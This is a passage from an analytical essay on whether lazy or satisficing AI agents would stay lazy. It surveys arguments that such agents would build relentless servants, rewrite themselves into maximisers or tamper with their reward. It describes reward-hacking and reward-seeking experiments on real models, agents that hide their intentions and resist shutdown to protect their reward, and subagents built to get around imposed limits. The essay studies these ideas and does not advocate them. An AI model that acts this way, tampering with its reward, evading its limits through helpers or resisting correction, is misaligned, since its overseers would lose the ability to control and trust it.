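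According to Arbital, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano also gives significant probability, though not the greatest, to the possibility that only certain goals can remain stable in a powerful agent with limited resources. These might be goals that depend directly on what the agent senses, because an agent that retrains itself could supervise its training on other goals less well. If so, a dislike of effort might be more likely to remain stable than many goals, since an agent can read its own energy use or step count more directly than it can measure human welfare. But the agent would then dislike high readings rather than effort itself, and it might find it easier to change the readings than to rest.

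Competition could make lazy agents rare even if none of them ever changed its goals. In the discussion under the Arbital entry, Christiano suggests that systems which simply want to reproduce and expand their influence may have a fundamental advantage. If an industrious agent makes two copies of itself in the time a lazy one makes one, and the copies do the same, then after ten rounds there are about 59,000 industrious agents and 1,024 lazy ones. The lazy agents are then less than 2% of the total.

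## The view that a lazy agent would build or become a harder-working one

The third view is that a lazy agent would itself build a harder-working agent or become one, whereas in that race the industrious agents come from somewhere else.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for this view in the online resources for their book, partly with thought experiments about lazy people and partly with forecasts about training. Stuart Armstrong reached a similar conclusion in 2011 with a short formal argument about satisficers. The two arguments concern different kinds of laziness, so a good reply to one may not answer the other.

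### The lazy person's servant

*If Anyone Builds It* describes a person who hates doing any more work than necessary and therefore seems safe to be around. This person sees a reasonable chance to create a much harder-working servant who would take over all their work for good. Someone who hates work has a strong reason to do this, since they only have to create the servant once. But the servant need not share its maker's habits, so the maker's laziness no longer limits what gets done.

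A second version leaves out the hatred of work. Someone who just finishes a job and then stops might find it about as easy to build a harder-working mind as to do the job. This supports a weaker conclusion, because such a person has no reason to avoid building one but, unlike someone who hates work, has no reason to prefer it either.

The idea appeared before the book, in a comment under *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. A reader warned that a simple way to reach a modest target is often to build a "minion" that gathers as many resources as it can. The minion may then keep gathering them after its maker is satisfied. Arbital concludes that building a second, relentless AI should not count as mild optimisation, even if doing so takes the first AI very little effort.

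*If Anyone Builds It* also predicts that a lazy AI would not mind "curing" itself of its laziness, as long as there was a sufficiently lazy way to do so. But for an agent that dislikes its own work, a cure is much less attractive than a servant that does the work in its place, because the cured agent would do more work itself. Judged by its present goals, the agent never gains from such a change, as Su's model of effort illustrates. The prediction is more plausible for an agent that merely stops when the job is done, or for one that doesn't count the work of its later self as its own.

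The friendly genie supports a different step in the argument. Someone who would let the genie wipe out malaria is lazy but not easily satisfied. Greater ability can do some of what the genie does, because *If Anyone Builds It* points out that a smarter agent with more resources gets more done with the same effort. An agent that never spent more than an hour on any problem could still change the world if an hour was enough to design a vaccine.

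*Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, adds that a single unlimited preference is enough to keep an agent from ever being fully satisfied, even if its other preferences are easily met. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but people with enough oxygen don't go on stockpiling it. Most people also want a better world, and that wish has no such limit, so they are never fully satisfied. The same would be true of an AI with many modest goals and one unlimited one. A modest goal can also have this effect if the AI wants to protect the result forever or, as with the single pink car, can never be certain it has succeeded.

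This argument shows that an agent may always want something more, but the agent may still not work for it, because its dislike of effort can outweigh what it would gain from more work. The genie removes the effort, so people's answers to the genie are a poor guide to what they would do if they had to work for what they wanted.

### What training would produce

Readers can check the reasoning about servants and genies without building anything, but the rest of the case is mostly forecasts. In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that gradient descent, the standard method of training AI models by many small adjustments, could produce a model that talks and behaves like a lazy person. It might even refuse if someone suggested that it build a dangerous servant. But they predict that the laziness would not last in an AI capable enough to develop miracle cures, even if some of it was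 real and not just role-play.

They also imagine a much more serious attempt, in which a large international project trains an AI on problems designed to penalise it for doing too much, for trying hard where an easy solution would do, and for persisting when a problem takes too much effort. They still expect "something like a surface patch", with the AI acting lazily in familiar situations but without laziness built into all of its planning. They doubt that training would reliably find a deeper change that kept the AI lazy as it reflected and modified itself, and kept it from ever wanting to build a harder-working AI.

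Another forecast is that developers will not want lazy AIs. *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, from If Anyone Builds It, says a few simple drug discoveries might cure Alzheimer's disease, but predicts that curing ageing would take a dogged and strategic AI. Some people are lazy or give up at the first difficulty, but humanity's largest achievements in science and engineering depend on people and institutions that persist. This is a good reason to expect companies to select against laziness, but it isn't evidence that a lazy AI would get rid of its own laziness.

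The forecasts are hard to test on existing systems. In the February 2026 forum discussion *What concrete mechanisms could lead to AI models having open-ended goals?*, the author observed that models of the time finished their tasks and stopped, without trying to become ever more certain of success. One reader replied that they stopped mainly because their abilities were limited, and that a model with the same values and "tomorrow's capabilities" would behave like a maximiser. If so, a model that stops today is weak evidence against the forecasts. But the reply also makes the forecasts harder to refute, since their supporters can always say that a model that stops is not yet capable enough.

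Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), responding to critics who say their work will destroy the world, complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's book relies on vague theoretical arguments illustrated with parables and analogies. The complaint is partly fair here, although Yudkowsky and Soares partly anticipate it by describing the lazy person and the combined preferences as simplifications of an underlying reason that is harder to explain.

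### Is relentless planning simpler?

*If Anyone Builds It* claims that "Push on reality in the following direction" is a simpler and more stable basis for planning than pushing "a little, but not too much". A lazy planner would also have to avoid building anything that pushes harder and avoid trying too hard to push by exactly the right amount. Training has to get each of these restrictions right, and later changes to the AI could undo them.

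*Smart AIs Spot Lies and Opportunities*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of an AI trained to believe the Earth is flat. The AI might keep this belief while it is immature, but it will later meet contrary evidence in shadows, ships on the horizon and the orbits of the planets. The same abilities that make it good at predicting other things will then correct the mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares expect something similar when training makes an AI avoid an effective way of achieving its goals. The general abilities it uses to overcome obstacles will eventually overcome this one too. They think a lasting flaw of this kind is possible in principle, and assume that a far-future civilisation with a deep understanding of minds could build one in.

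How well the comparison fits depends on what the AI wants. If an AI wants to cure diseases and training has added a reluctance to work hard, the reluctance gets in the way of the cures, so the AI has a reason to work around it. But if the AI wants cures and also wants to avoid effort for its own sake, the same abilities would help it find cures that take little work. No discovery about the world could show a final dislike of effort to be false, in the way that shadows and ships are evidence against a flat Earth.

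The claim about simplicity has a similar weakness. The lazy planner's description is long partly because it lists each thing the planner must avoid. Subtracting a single effort term that counted everything the agent set in motion could discourage all of them. But that total might be very hard to measure, and specifying the measurement would then make the description complex again.

Yudkowsky and Soares base the claim on a lesson they see recurring in research on the problem. Arbital's *Other-izing* poses the open problem of finding a decision rule that an agent with limited computing power can follow and would keep on reflection. Maximising fails the first requirement, since no real agent can calculate the expected utility of everything it might do. A "meliorizer", which keeps its current plan until it finds a better one, may fail the second, because it may find that becoming a maximiser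 is better.

Satisficing has the same instability, and it can also be wasteful. Suppose an agent accepts any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95, and has a plan worth 0.98. It may also accept a gamble with a 97% chance of that plan and a 3% chance of one worth nothing, because 0.97 × 0.98 is just over 0.95. These failures give the simplicity claim some support, but they don't prove that the problem has no solution, and none of the rejected rules includes a penalty for effort.

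### Why a satisficer might become a maximiser

Armstrong's argument in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* rests on the claim that expected utility is at least as high when an agent maximises it as when an otherwise identical agent satisfices. This is because a maximiser always takes the option with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes takes another. Armstrong makes an exception for cases in which other agents punish an agent specifically for being a maximiser.

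Suppose a satisficer has a complicated plan that would meet its threshold. It could carry out the plan itself, or it could turn itself into a maximiser and leave the plan to its new self. The second option also meets the threshold, by the inequality. It may also be easier if rewriting itself is simple, as it would be for an agent that routinely improves itself. Armstrong concludes that satisficers are likely to be as dangerous as maximisers unless their designers find a very good way to forbid every version of this move.

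The inequality shows only that changing is acceptable to a satisficer whenever staying the same is, not that the satisficer prefers to change. One reader asked why an agent that already expected to meet its threshold would not be content to remain a satisficer. The reply was that the agent might not meet the threshold if it remained a satisficer, but would meet it by becoming a maximiser.

Even indifference could be dangerous over time, because a satisficer may accept becoming a maximiser, and a maximiser has no similar reason to change back. Suppose a satisficer chooses at random among acceptable options, and one in twenty of them would make it a maximiser. After fifty choices, it has about an 8% chance of still being a satisficer. Nobody knows the true proportion, but Arbital suggests that opportunities to become a maximiser are everywhere, since at many points in an agent's thinking, taking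 the best option is as easy as taking a random good one.

BruceyB, a reader of the essay, found a case in which a satisficer has a positive reason to change. Sally the Satisficer wants an expected total of at least 9 paperclips and is on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she can accept 9 or turn them down and get 10.

Sally knows that as a satisficer she would take the 9 paperclips, because they meet her threshold. Before the toss she therefore expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5 paperclips, which is below her threshold. A maximiser would wait for the 10, and would expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. Sally therefore rewrites herself as a maximiser before the game starts, because she can't meet her threshold any other way.

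The example depends on Sally making each choice separately. If she could choose a strategy for the whole game and keep to it, she would plan to turn down the first prize and would not need to rewrite herself. Armstrong takes this as further support, since a satisficer that plans this way already behaves like a maximiser in many situations. But Sally cannot be lazy in the game show, because 9 is the most that anyone can expect. As another reader pointed out, when several strategies meet the threshold, a satisficer that chooses whole strategies can still settle for one that is not the best. With a threshold of 8.5, Sally could take the first prize without rewriting herself.

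### Making contentment part of the goal

One reader raised a more basic objection, that Armstrong gave his satisficer the wrong utility function. If the agent is content with nine paperclips, the reader argued, its utility function should include that contentment. Otherwise the agent is like a man who wants only money and can exempt himself from the law whenever he likes, so nobody should be surprised when he stops obeying it.

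The game show illustrates the difference. Suppose first that Sally's utility rises with each paperclip up to the ninth and then stays the same. The tenth paperclip is worth nothing to her, so she expects a utility of 8.5 whether she takes the first prize or waits for the second, and she gains nothing by rewriting herself.

Next, suppose that she values every paperclip but dislikes effort, and counts the effort of waiting for the second prize as a loss of 2. By her own standards the second prize is then worth 8, so she prefers the first. If she became an agent that cared only about paperclips, she would wait, and the expected value of the game by her present standards would fall from 8.5 to 8.

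| What Sally wants | Value if she stays as she is | Value if she becomes a paperclip maximiser | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| An expected total of at least 9 paperclips | 8.5 (too low) | 9 (enough) | Changes |
| Paperclips, up to the ninth | 8.5 | 8.5 | Has no preference |
| Paperclips, minus effort | 8.5 | 8 | Stays as she is |

If Sally counted the effort of waiting as a loss of only 0.5, she would wait for the second prize. She would not have to give up her dislike of effort, because working a little harder would already be the better choice by her own standards.

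Armstrong answered that an agent with contentment in its utility function is a maximiser with a bounded utility function, and that the disagreement was about words. He and his critic then agreed on how each kind of agent would behave. The difference in behaviour matters more than the wording, and it is large when somebody offers the agent a chance to change. An upper limit on utility removes Sally's wish to change but, unlike an effort term, gives her no reason to refuse. She might still become a maximiser by accident or because a designer found it convenient.

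### Setting an upper limit as well

*Not all non-maximisers become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2017) describes an agent that would usually refuse to become a maximiser for a different reason. This "doubly bounded satisficer" wants its expected utility to stay between a lower and an upper bound. If Sally wanted to expect between 8 and 8.8 paperclips, she would remain a satisficer, because as a maximiser she would expect 9, which is too many.

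Armstrong's *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017) explains why the upper bound matters. If an agent has only a lower threshold, extra expected utility never makes an option unacceptable, so whenever any option is acceptable, the one a maximiser would choose is too. Adding an upper bound may rule out the maximiser's choice because its expected utility is too high.

The agent can behave oddly, however. Armstrong imagines that it will see two numbers, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and that its utility will be whichever it picks. Always picking the larger gives an average of 2/3, and picking at random gives 1/2, so an agent whose two bounds lie just either side of 1/2 can pick at random. It can also pick the larger number when both are above 1/2 and otherwise pick at random, which gives an average of 25/48. (Armstrong's figure is 19/48, which must be an error, since it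 is worse than chance.) No maximiser with a natural utility function would follow this second policy, so the agent has not simply become a maximiser of some other utility function.

Armstrong called the design "not useful for anything directly" and did not present it as a safe AI. Its main weakness is that it limits only the average. For example, an agent that wants the expected number of paperclips to be between 8 and 10 could build a relentless machine that would make 900, and give it a 1% chance of switching on. The expected total is 9, so the agent is satisfied despite the 1% chance that the machine runs. Armstrong conceded that an agent that can mix an extreme plan with deliberate inefficiency in this way "isn't really any better" than a satisficer. He also expected it to rewrite itself quickly into something else, though not necessarily a maximiser.

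*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes a later design, an agent that also aims for a range of expected results. For each action it considers, the agent shifts the range, and narrows it if necessary, to fit what the action can achieve. It avoids maximising in more situations than a satisficer does.

Arbital describes another candidate, the quantilizer, which picks at random from, say, the top 1% of possible outcomes. It avoids narrowing the future further than that, so it does not treat becoming or building a maximiser as equally acceptable. But it may fail to achieve good long-term results that would be very unlikely without its help.

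### Which kinds of laziness the argument threatens

Tucker (2016), in *How to think about satisficing*, distinguishes two ways people choose less than the best. Some aim at the best but settle for less because another consideration counts against the best option. Others turn down the better option because a good enough one gives them what they really want. An agent with an effort term resembles the first group, and Sally, who can use only nine paperclips, resembles the second.

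Armstrong's original satisficer is lazy only because a rule makes it stop. Its utility function always ranks more above less and includes no penalty for having more, so the agent fits neither description. It has no reason to protect the rule, and in cases like the game show it has a reason to drop it. The argument that lazy agents become maximisers is strongest for this kind of laziness.

An effort term in the agent's utility function is much better protected from removal. Everitt and colleagues proved that the ability to self-modify is harmless if an agent foresees the effects of each change and judges them by its current utility function. If that function includes a dislike of effort, the agent will count the extra effort that would follow from removing the dislike as a reason to keep it.

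The proof assumes that the agent always makes the best choice. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, examined what happens when it does not. They compared an agent whose every choice can be slightly worse than the best one with an agent that always makes the best choice according to a slightly wrong utility function. Both agents can rewrite themselves freely and value later benefits less than earlier ones.

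Suppose the error is 0.01, each step is worth at most 1, and the agents value each step at 90% of the one before, so the whole future is worth at most 10. In the worst case, the agent with the wrong utility function loses about 0.2 of the 10, and this loss does not grow with time. The careless chooser's worst-case loss starts at about 0.01 but reaches about 1 by the 45th step and the full 10 by the 67th. A change that will do great harm later can look like a tiny loss today, so the careless chooser may allow it. Tětek and colleagues stress that not every such agent will do this badly.

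This result suggests a risk for agents with a real dislike of effort. Choosing carefully takes effort, so such an agent has a reason to choose carelessly. It may then make the mistake of accepting a change that removes its dislike of effort and makes it industrious, because the extra work is too far off to seem worth worrying about.

The danger that a lazy agent will build a harder-working servant remains even if the agent never makes such a mistake. If the effort term counts only the agent's own work, the agent can always dislike effort and build the servant to spare itself work.

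## The view that a capable agent would end up doing nothing

The fourth view predicts that greater ability leads to inactivity, because a sufficiently capable agent will alter whatever measures its success and then stop working. An agent might find this easier than building a servant, which still takes work.

### The Lebowski theorem

The best-known version of this view began as a joke in a 2018 tweet by the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach, who proposed that no superintelligent AI will "bother with a task that is harder than hacking its reward function". He called this the Lebowski theorem, after the idle hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*. A blog post, *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*, presents it as an answer to Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns the Earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories. On Bach's account, the AI would foresee how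 much work this involved and change itself to stop caring about paperclips.

The post also quotes an earlier version of this view from Stanisław Lem's 1971 novel *The Futurological Congress*, in which a dim machine does as it is told, but a smart one first compares doing the task with getting out of it and picks whichever is easier. Some of Lem's computers pretend to be stupid so that people will leave them in peace.

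Tampering with a reward can be attractive because it is easier than the task or because it yields more reward. Suppose a task yields a reward of 10 for 6 units of effort, and tampering yields the same reward for 1 unit. An agent that subtracts effort from reward values the task at 4 and tampering at 9, so it tampers. An agent that cares only about reward has no preference between them. If tampering yielded 1,000, both agents would choose it, even if it took 50 units of effort. Bach's wording is about difficulty, so taken literally it applies best to an agent that is already lazy.

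### A puzzle-solver that rewrites its score

Menezes relies on the size of the reward instead. In the sliding-tile puzzle, where a solution is worth 100 minus the number of moves, the best available score is 98. Menezes then lets the agent replace its utility function with one that is infinite for every arrangement of the tiles, which it might do by editing its own program or persuading a person to edit it. No solution can score higher, so the agent chooses the rewrite and becomes inert.

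Menezes thinks that protecting the utility function would only delay this, because a superintelligence can by definition find ways around the protection that no human designer could foresee. The delay could even be harmful, because an AI that is smarter than people but can't yet defeat the protection still pursues its original goal, with all the usual dangers. Better protection therefore widens the range of ability in which an AI is dangerous. It also gives the AI more time to start an evolutionary process, which might produce agents that never become inert.

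The prediction that a capable agent would do nothing covers only designed agents, whose goals people specify. Evolved creatures have no explicit utility function, but they have drives such as hunger, loneliness and boredom, and natural selection removes variations that do not lead to survival and reproduction. An animal that could make itself feel permanently fed would starve. Menezes therefore expects an evolved superintelligence to remain active and to put its own persistence above everything else.

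The boundary between design and evolution may be less clear in practice. Menezes concedes this for genetic programming, in which people set the problems that evolving programs must solve to persist. Commercial development could have a similar effect. A company whose AI becomes inert will probably discard it and try another design, and after enough attempts the AIs still in use will be those that kept working. Inertness could then be rare among the AIs people run, even if most designs tended towards it.

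### Why the agent might refuse

A superintelligence that could rewrite its utility function would not necessarily want to. If an agent judges a change by the goals it has when it decides, as Gandhi does with the pill, the argument from the puzzle fails. The agent's original function assigns 98 to a solved puzzle and no more than 0 to an untouched one. The infinite value comes from a function the agent does not yet have. Menezes compares 98 with infinity as if they were on one scale, but a utility number has no meaning apart from the outcomes it ranks.

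Changing its score is worthless to an agent unless the score was its goal, in which case the agent gets everything it wanted. A student who wants to speak French, for example, gains nothing by changing a mark in the school's records.

Everitt and colleagues make this precise by distinguishing three value functions, which are rules for estimating how well a plan will turn out. In their example, an AI plays chess through a text interface and receives rewards for winning. A bug lets it type a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens. Suppose each win brings a reward of 1, and the AI expects to win 60 of its next 100 games if it leaves its utility function alone. If it uses the command, it will have no reason to play well and will win only 10.

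| Kind of agent | Utility function it applies to future games | Allows for playing worse after the change? | Value of leaving the function alone | Value of changing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Makes no difference | 60 | 100 |
| Ignorant | The one it has now | No | 60 | 60 |
| Realistic | The one it has now | Yes | 60 | 10 |

The hedonistic agent uses the command to set its utility to the maximum, and Everitt and colleagues proved that no policy is better for such an agent. The ignorant agent is indifferent to the command because it assumes it will go on playing as it does now, so it may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent does not change its utility function.

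The result that self-modification is harmless therefore applies only to realistic agents. But these agents will also resist their designers' attempts to correct a badly chosen goal.

Menezes is therefore right that hedonistic agents would rewrite their own goals, but this doesn't settle whether they would then do nothing. Everitt and colleagues warn that designers could build such agents by following the usual pattern of reinforcement learning (training by reward) if they have the agent optimise its current utility at every step.

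### When the reward is what the agent wants

Everitt and colleagues add in a footnote that their result covers changes to the utility function but not to the information that the function uses. The chess AI's utility is the reward it receives. Even if the AI is realistic, it could alter the chess program so that every game brings a reward of 1. Its present utility function assigns this a value of 100 and honest play a value of 60, so the AI has a reason to tamper without changing its goal. An AI that wanted to win games would gain nothing from false reports of victory.

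An agent trained by reward might come to want either the outcomes its trainers reward or the reward itself. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) consider an agent that receives a large reward whenever something in the world satisfies its trainers. The agent may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied them, and no observation can prove it wrong, because the satisfying event and the reward have always occurred together.

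*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares a capable agent to a bear that was taught as a cub to do tricks for fish. Once the bear is grown and knows its own strength, it can simply take the fish. An AI that understood its own training might notice that each past success put a high number in a certain place in a computer's memory. It could then write the number there itself, at every moment, without waiting for a task.

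These arguments concern idealised agents, but there is now some evidence about real models. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during a training run that included no safety training. They trained copies on invented documents, leading some to believe that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and others to believe the reverse. In a test where finishing a task meant breaking a promise, a late version broke it 87% of the time if it believed that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% if it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

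The late version clearly responded to its beliefs about reward, but it may not have wanted reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues deliberately include models that seek a grader's approval to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding modification. A false score might help such a model for a while, but it would not satisfy that other goal. Only a model that wanted reward as a final goal would fit Bach's joke.

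Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests a more direct check, called an honest test. Developers would truthfully offer an AI full control of its own training inside an isolated container and see whether it set its reward to the maximum. An AI that cared only about its current reward should in theory do so, even if it knew that the developers might then not deploy it. Getting the AI to believe the offer is difficult, because it may suspect that the developers will interrupt it and train it to behave differently.

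### Keeping the reward coming

An agent that has taken control of its reward may still have plenty to do. If it wants as much reward as possible over time, it needs its computer to keep running. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that it would therefore try to stop people from switching it off and try to secure electricity and spare parts. This might require control of much of the economy. Until it had a workable plan for doing this, it would have reason to hide its intentions and behave well.

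Ring and Orseau (2011) reached a similar conclusion with a formal model in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They gave each agent a "delusion box", a device that let it control its own inputs. Under reasonable assumptions, an agent trained by reward then behaved exactly like one whose only task was to survive.

A dislike of effort could limit this work. Suppose a tampering agent receives a reward of 1 a day and has a 1% chance each day of being shut down, so it can expect about 100 days of reward. Guarding its computer would halve the risk and give it an expected 200 days. If the effort of guarding subtracts 0.1 a day, those 200 days are worth 180, so the agent guards its computer. If the effort subtracts 0.6 a day, they are worth only 80, which is less than the 100 it can expect without guarding, so it does nothing. An agent with no dislike of effort would always guard its computer,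 so a tampering agent that stayed idle would do so because of laziness rather than tampering.

Whether the agent has a reason to prevent being switched off depends on what it wants. Menezes's agent has none, because his constant function gives infinite value to every outcome, including being switched off. Everitt and colleagues think a hedonistic agent that has rewritten itself might care only about surviving to enjoy its score, or might not care whether it is shut down. They leave open the exact conditions for each.

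The period over which the agent wants reward also matters. Redwood Research points out that an AI may want high reward only on its current episode, meaning the set of actions that share a reward. A short episode leaves little time to seize control of anything. But if the AI treats its whole deployment as one long episode, taking over becomes a much more plausible way to get a high reward.

### Inertness is not laziness

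A lazy agent prefers doing less, other things being equal. An agent with a constant utility function has no preferences, so it doesn't prefer rest to work. Because every action is equally good to it, Menezes's agent could keep sliding tiles forever. It becomes inert only if it breaks ties in favour of doing nothing.

If someone tried to put it to work, a lazy agent would look for an easy way to avoid working, while an inert one would not mind either way.

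A lazy agent even has a reason not to become inert. In the earlier example based on Su's model, an agent that dislikes effort does best at half effort, where the benefit minus the effort is 0.5. If it rewrote its utility function and then did nothing, it would have neither benefit nor effort, and by its present goals it would be 0.5 worse off. An agent that wanted only to avoid effort would lose nothing by stopping, but it could stop without a rewrite, and after a rewrite it would no longer object to being made to work.

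Neglecting a task does not always save effort either. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained small learning agents to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a grid world. The agents had simulated needs to explore, pick things up and open doors, and these needs grew over time. They earned reward for relieving the needs as well as for reaching the goal. Some agents also had an action that reset all their needs to zero. These agents learned the task in only 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 for agents without the action.

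The agents that failed kept their needs low but were not idle. They took more than 600 of the 640 allowed steps, choosing actions almost at random. The shortest solution typically took about 17 steps.

The agents that neglected the task were also not getting the most reward. Relieving needs could earn at most 0.75 per attempt, however often an agent used the reset. The best solutions that Metoyer found used it once or twice, still reached the goal, and earned at least 1.46, about twice what the failed agents earned. So in this case a perfect reward maximiser would have tampered and also finished the task, while the limited learner neglected it. The Lebowski theorem, by contrast, predicts neglect from the most capable agents. It might still hold for an AI that could set its entire reward to the maximum, since finishing the task would then add nothing.

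Metoyer also tried subtracting a small amount of reward for each reset. In one version of the task, the agents succeeded in 1 of 20 runs with no penalty, 3 of 20 with a penalty of 0.01, and all 20 with a penalty of 0.1. The penalty didn't make the task easier, so the agents had failed because of the reset, not because they were reluctant to do the work. If they had been lazy, making the work easier would have been the more natural remedy.

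## Whose effort counts, and what counts as effort

Two agents that both dislike effort can still make opposite choices, because their effort terms can measure different things. An effort term may cover only the agent's own work or others' work too, and it may count joules, hours or an unpleasant feeling. Much of the disagreement among the four views arises because their supporters have different versions in mind.

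### Building a helper

In an invented example, a task is worth 100 to an agent, which can do it alone with 50 units of effort. It can also spend 5 units building a much less efficient helper, which then spends 500 units on the task.

| Whose effort the agent counts | Value of doing the task alone | Value of building the helper |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 100 − 50 = 50 | 100 − 5 = 95 |
| Its own and the helper's | 100 − 50 = 50 | 100 − 505 = −405 |

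An agent that counts only its own effort builds the helper, even though total effort rises tenfold. The argument about the hard-working servant assumes this kind of agent. An agent that gives the helper's effort more than 9% of the weight it gives its own does the task itself, because building the helper saves the agent 45 units of effort but the helper spends 500.

Such an agent will still accept efficient help. If the helper needed only 30 units of effort, the total would be 35, and the agent would build it. But the effort term must also include helpers built by other helpers. Suppose the agent spends 5 units on a small helper, which spends another 5 building the big one. If the agent counts only its own effort and that of the helper it builds directly, it subtracts 10 and values the arrangement at 90, leaving out the big helper's effort.

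A designer could avoid tracing such chains by making the agent count everybody's effort. But then it would regard all work as a loss, including work that has nothing to do with the agent. If it could spend 20 units of effort to prevent 1,000 units of other people's work, perhaps by cutting the power to an office, it would come out 980 units ahead, even if those people wanted to do the work.

### Counting only the difference an agent makes

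Researchers who design penalties for side effects have met the same problem. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulated restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a diner. The agent only has to reach a certain square. But if its penalty covers every irreversible change since the start, it has a reason to take the dish off the belt, because eating the sushi is irreversible.

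One remedy is to compare what happens with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. The diner would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the meal adds nothing to the penalty. Leaving the office workers alone also adds nothing, since they would spend their 1,000 units anyway, but all 500 of the helper's units count because the helper would spend none without the agent.

The comparison must also ignore reductions in other people's work. If the agent got credit for every unit of work it prevented, cutting the power would still gain it 980. The measure that Krakovna and colleagues propose counts how an agent makes states of the world harder to reach, and gives no credit for making others easier to reach. A similar effort term would count only increases in other people's work, so the agent would lose 20 by cutting the power and gain nothing. The agent would also get no credit for sparing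 people work they hate, so its designers would have to reward that separately.

It also matters when the penalty counts a helper's work. Suppose an agent is rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt that was carrying it to destruction. If the penalty compares the world with one in which the agent never acted, the intact vase counts as a deviation, so the agent has a reason to put it back after collecting the reward. Krakovna and colleagues avoid this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. But a helper that is already running will keep working even if the agent does nothing, so this comparison doesn't count its later work. The effort term therefore has to include a forecast of all that work when the agent switches the helper on. If the forecast is 500 units and the helper does 50,000, the penalty misses 99% of the work.

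Counting every difference an agent makes can also hold it responsible for too much. Kinniment, in *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, thinks it would be very difficult to count the thinking of an agent's delegates and successors against it without also counting all future human thinking. Suppose an AI answers a retired chemist's question so well that she goes back to the laboratory for five years. She would not have done this work otherwise, so it counts against the AI just as a helper's work would, and the AI has a reason to give worse answers.

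### What an agent has made

The alternative is to count other agents' work as the agent's own effort only if it created them. Armstrong (2015), in *The subagent problem is really hard*, calls these created agents subagents and explains how they let an agent get around its limits. An AI that must achieve a goal within a set number of computer cycles, or a set amount of energy, can use part of that allowance to create a subagent with the same goal and no such limit.

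Armstrong thinks it is almost impossible to define a subagent. He asks whether the term covers a corporation, an employee, or a thousand pieces of code that run on different computers and occasionally communicate. A pile of rocks with water running through it could be conceptual art or a slow computer. Even a thermostat, as Arbital points out, keeps one part of the world at a particular temperature, so it steers the world slightly on its builder's behalf.

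Armstrong's best attempt at defining a subagent is an intelligence that can plan and that reacts to events. If a meteor were heading for Earth and something diverted it, that would be a sign of a subagent at work. But the maker could program its subagent not to react in whatever way the definition tests for. His follow-up, *Tackling the subagent problem* (2016), concludes more generally that any imperfect definition gives the maker a reason to build something just outside it.

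The follow-up tries instead to measure how much information a creation processes. An agent called Clippy wants a paperclip behind one of a hundred doors, and opening any door seals the others. An announcement will reveal the right door, but only after Clippy has gone to sleep, so Clippy programs a robot to act for it. A robot that picks a door at random succeeds 1% of the time, while one that can use the announcement always succeeds. The difference in success rates indicates how much thinking the robot does.

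Armstrong then adds a human guard. A robot with a neutron bomb can kill the guard without looking, while an unarmed robot has to bargain or trick its way past. The more destructive robot therefore needs to process less information, and might stay within a limit that the unarmed one would exceed. Armstrong expected the approach to fail without some further idea. In a later comment on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, he wrote that he felt the problem of identifying subagents was unsolvable.

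More precise definitions of an agent can still leave out the helper. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions had different consequences. A trained model whose parameters no longer change generally fails this test, because it would need retraining to behave differently, but the training process passes. A lazy agent that counted only the work of agents in this sense could therefore train a helper, freeze its parameters and run it for years, and only the training would count as effort.

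The boundary of the original agent is uncertain too. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) repeats the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. Similarly, an AI agent might include a whole neural network or only its last few layers. If it includes only the last few, the computing in the earlier layers is not the agent's own effort.

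Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument and leave the formal proof to later work. In practice a designer can choose a boundary, as a company decides which costs belong to which department. An arbitrary boundary does no harm if the agent ignores it, but an agent that wants its own total effort to be low has a reason to move work across it.

Designers might do better to restrict what kind of helper the agent may build. Arbital suggests that building a second AI could count as mild if the second AI optimises no harder than the first. This would allow a lazy agent to have lazy assistants, but someone would still have to measure how hard each one optimises. One reader of Armstrong's essay was reassured that people are powerful minds yet cannot make subagents. Another replied that people would be much better at it if they could copy and modify their own brains, which is much closer to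 an AI's position.

### Joules, steps or hours

Measuring effort requires a unit even when an agent works alone. In *Laziness in AI*, Henage (2022) proposes a harsh hourly penalty for hard work. Half of the AI's utility would depend on keeping its work below a threshold for the next hour. It would secure 50% of its utility for good after one hour of restraint, 75% after two and 87.5% after three. The threshold is a weakness because an AI could work just below it for ten years without penalty.

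In the discussion of Henage's proposal, a reader named Jon Garcia suggested measuring effort in energy or computation. The AI could estimate how many joules each possible goal would take and reject those that need too many. If it valued smiles, it would then speak kindly to people instead of wiring up their facial muscles, since the wiring takes far more energy. Or it could limit the computation it spends on planning, which would favour simple plans that people might find easier to understand.

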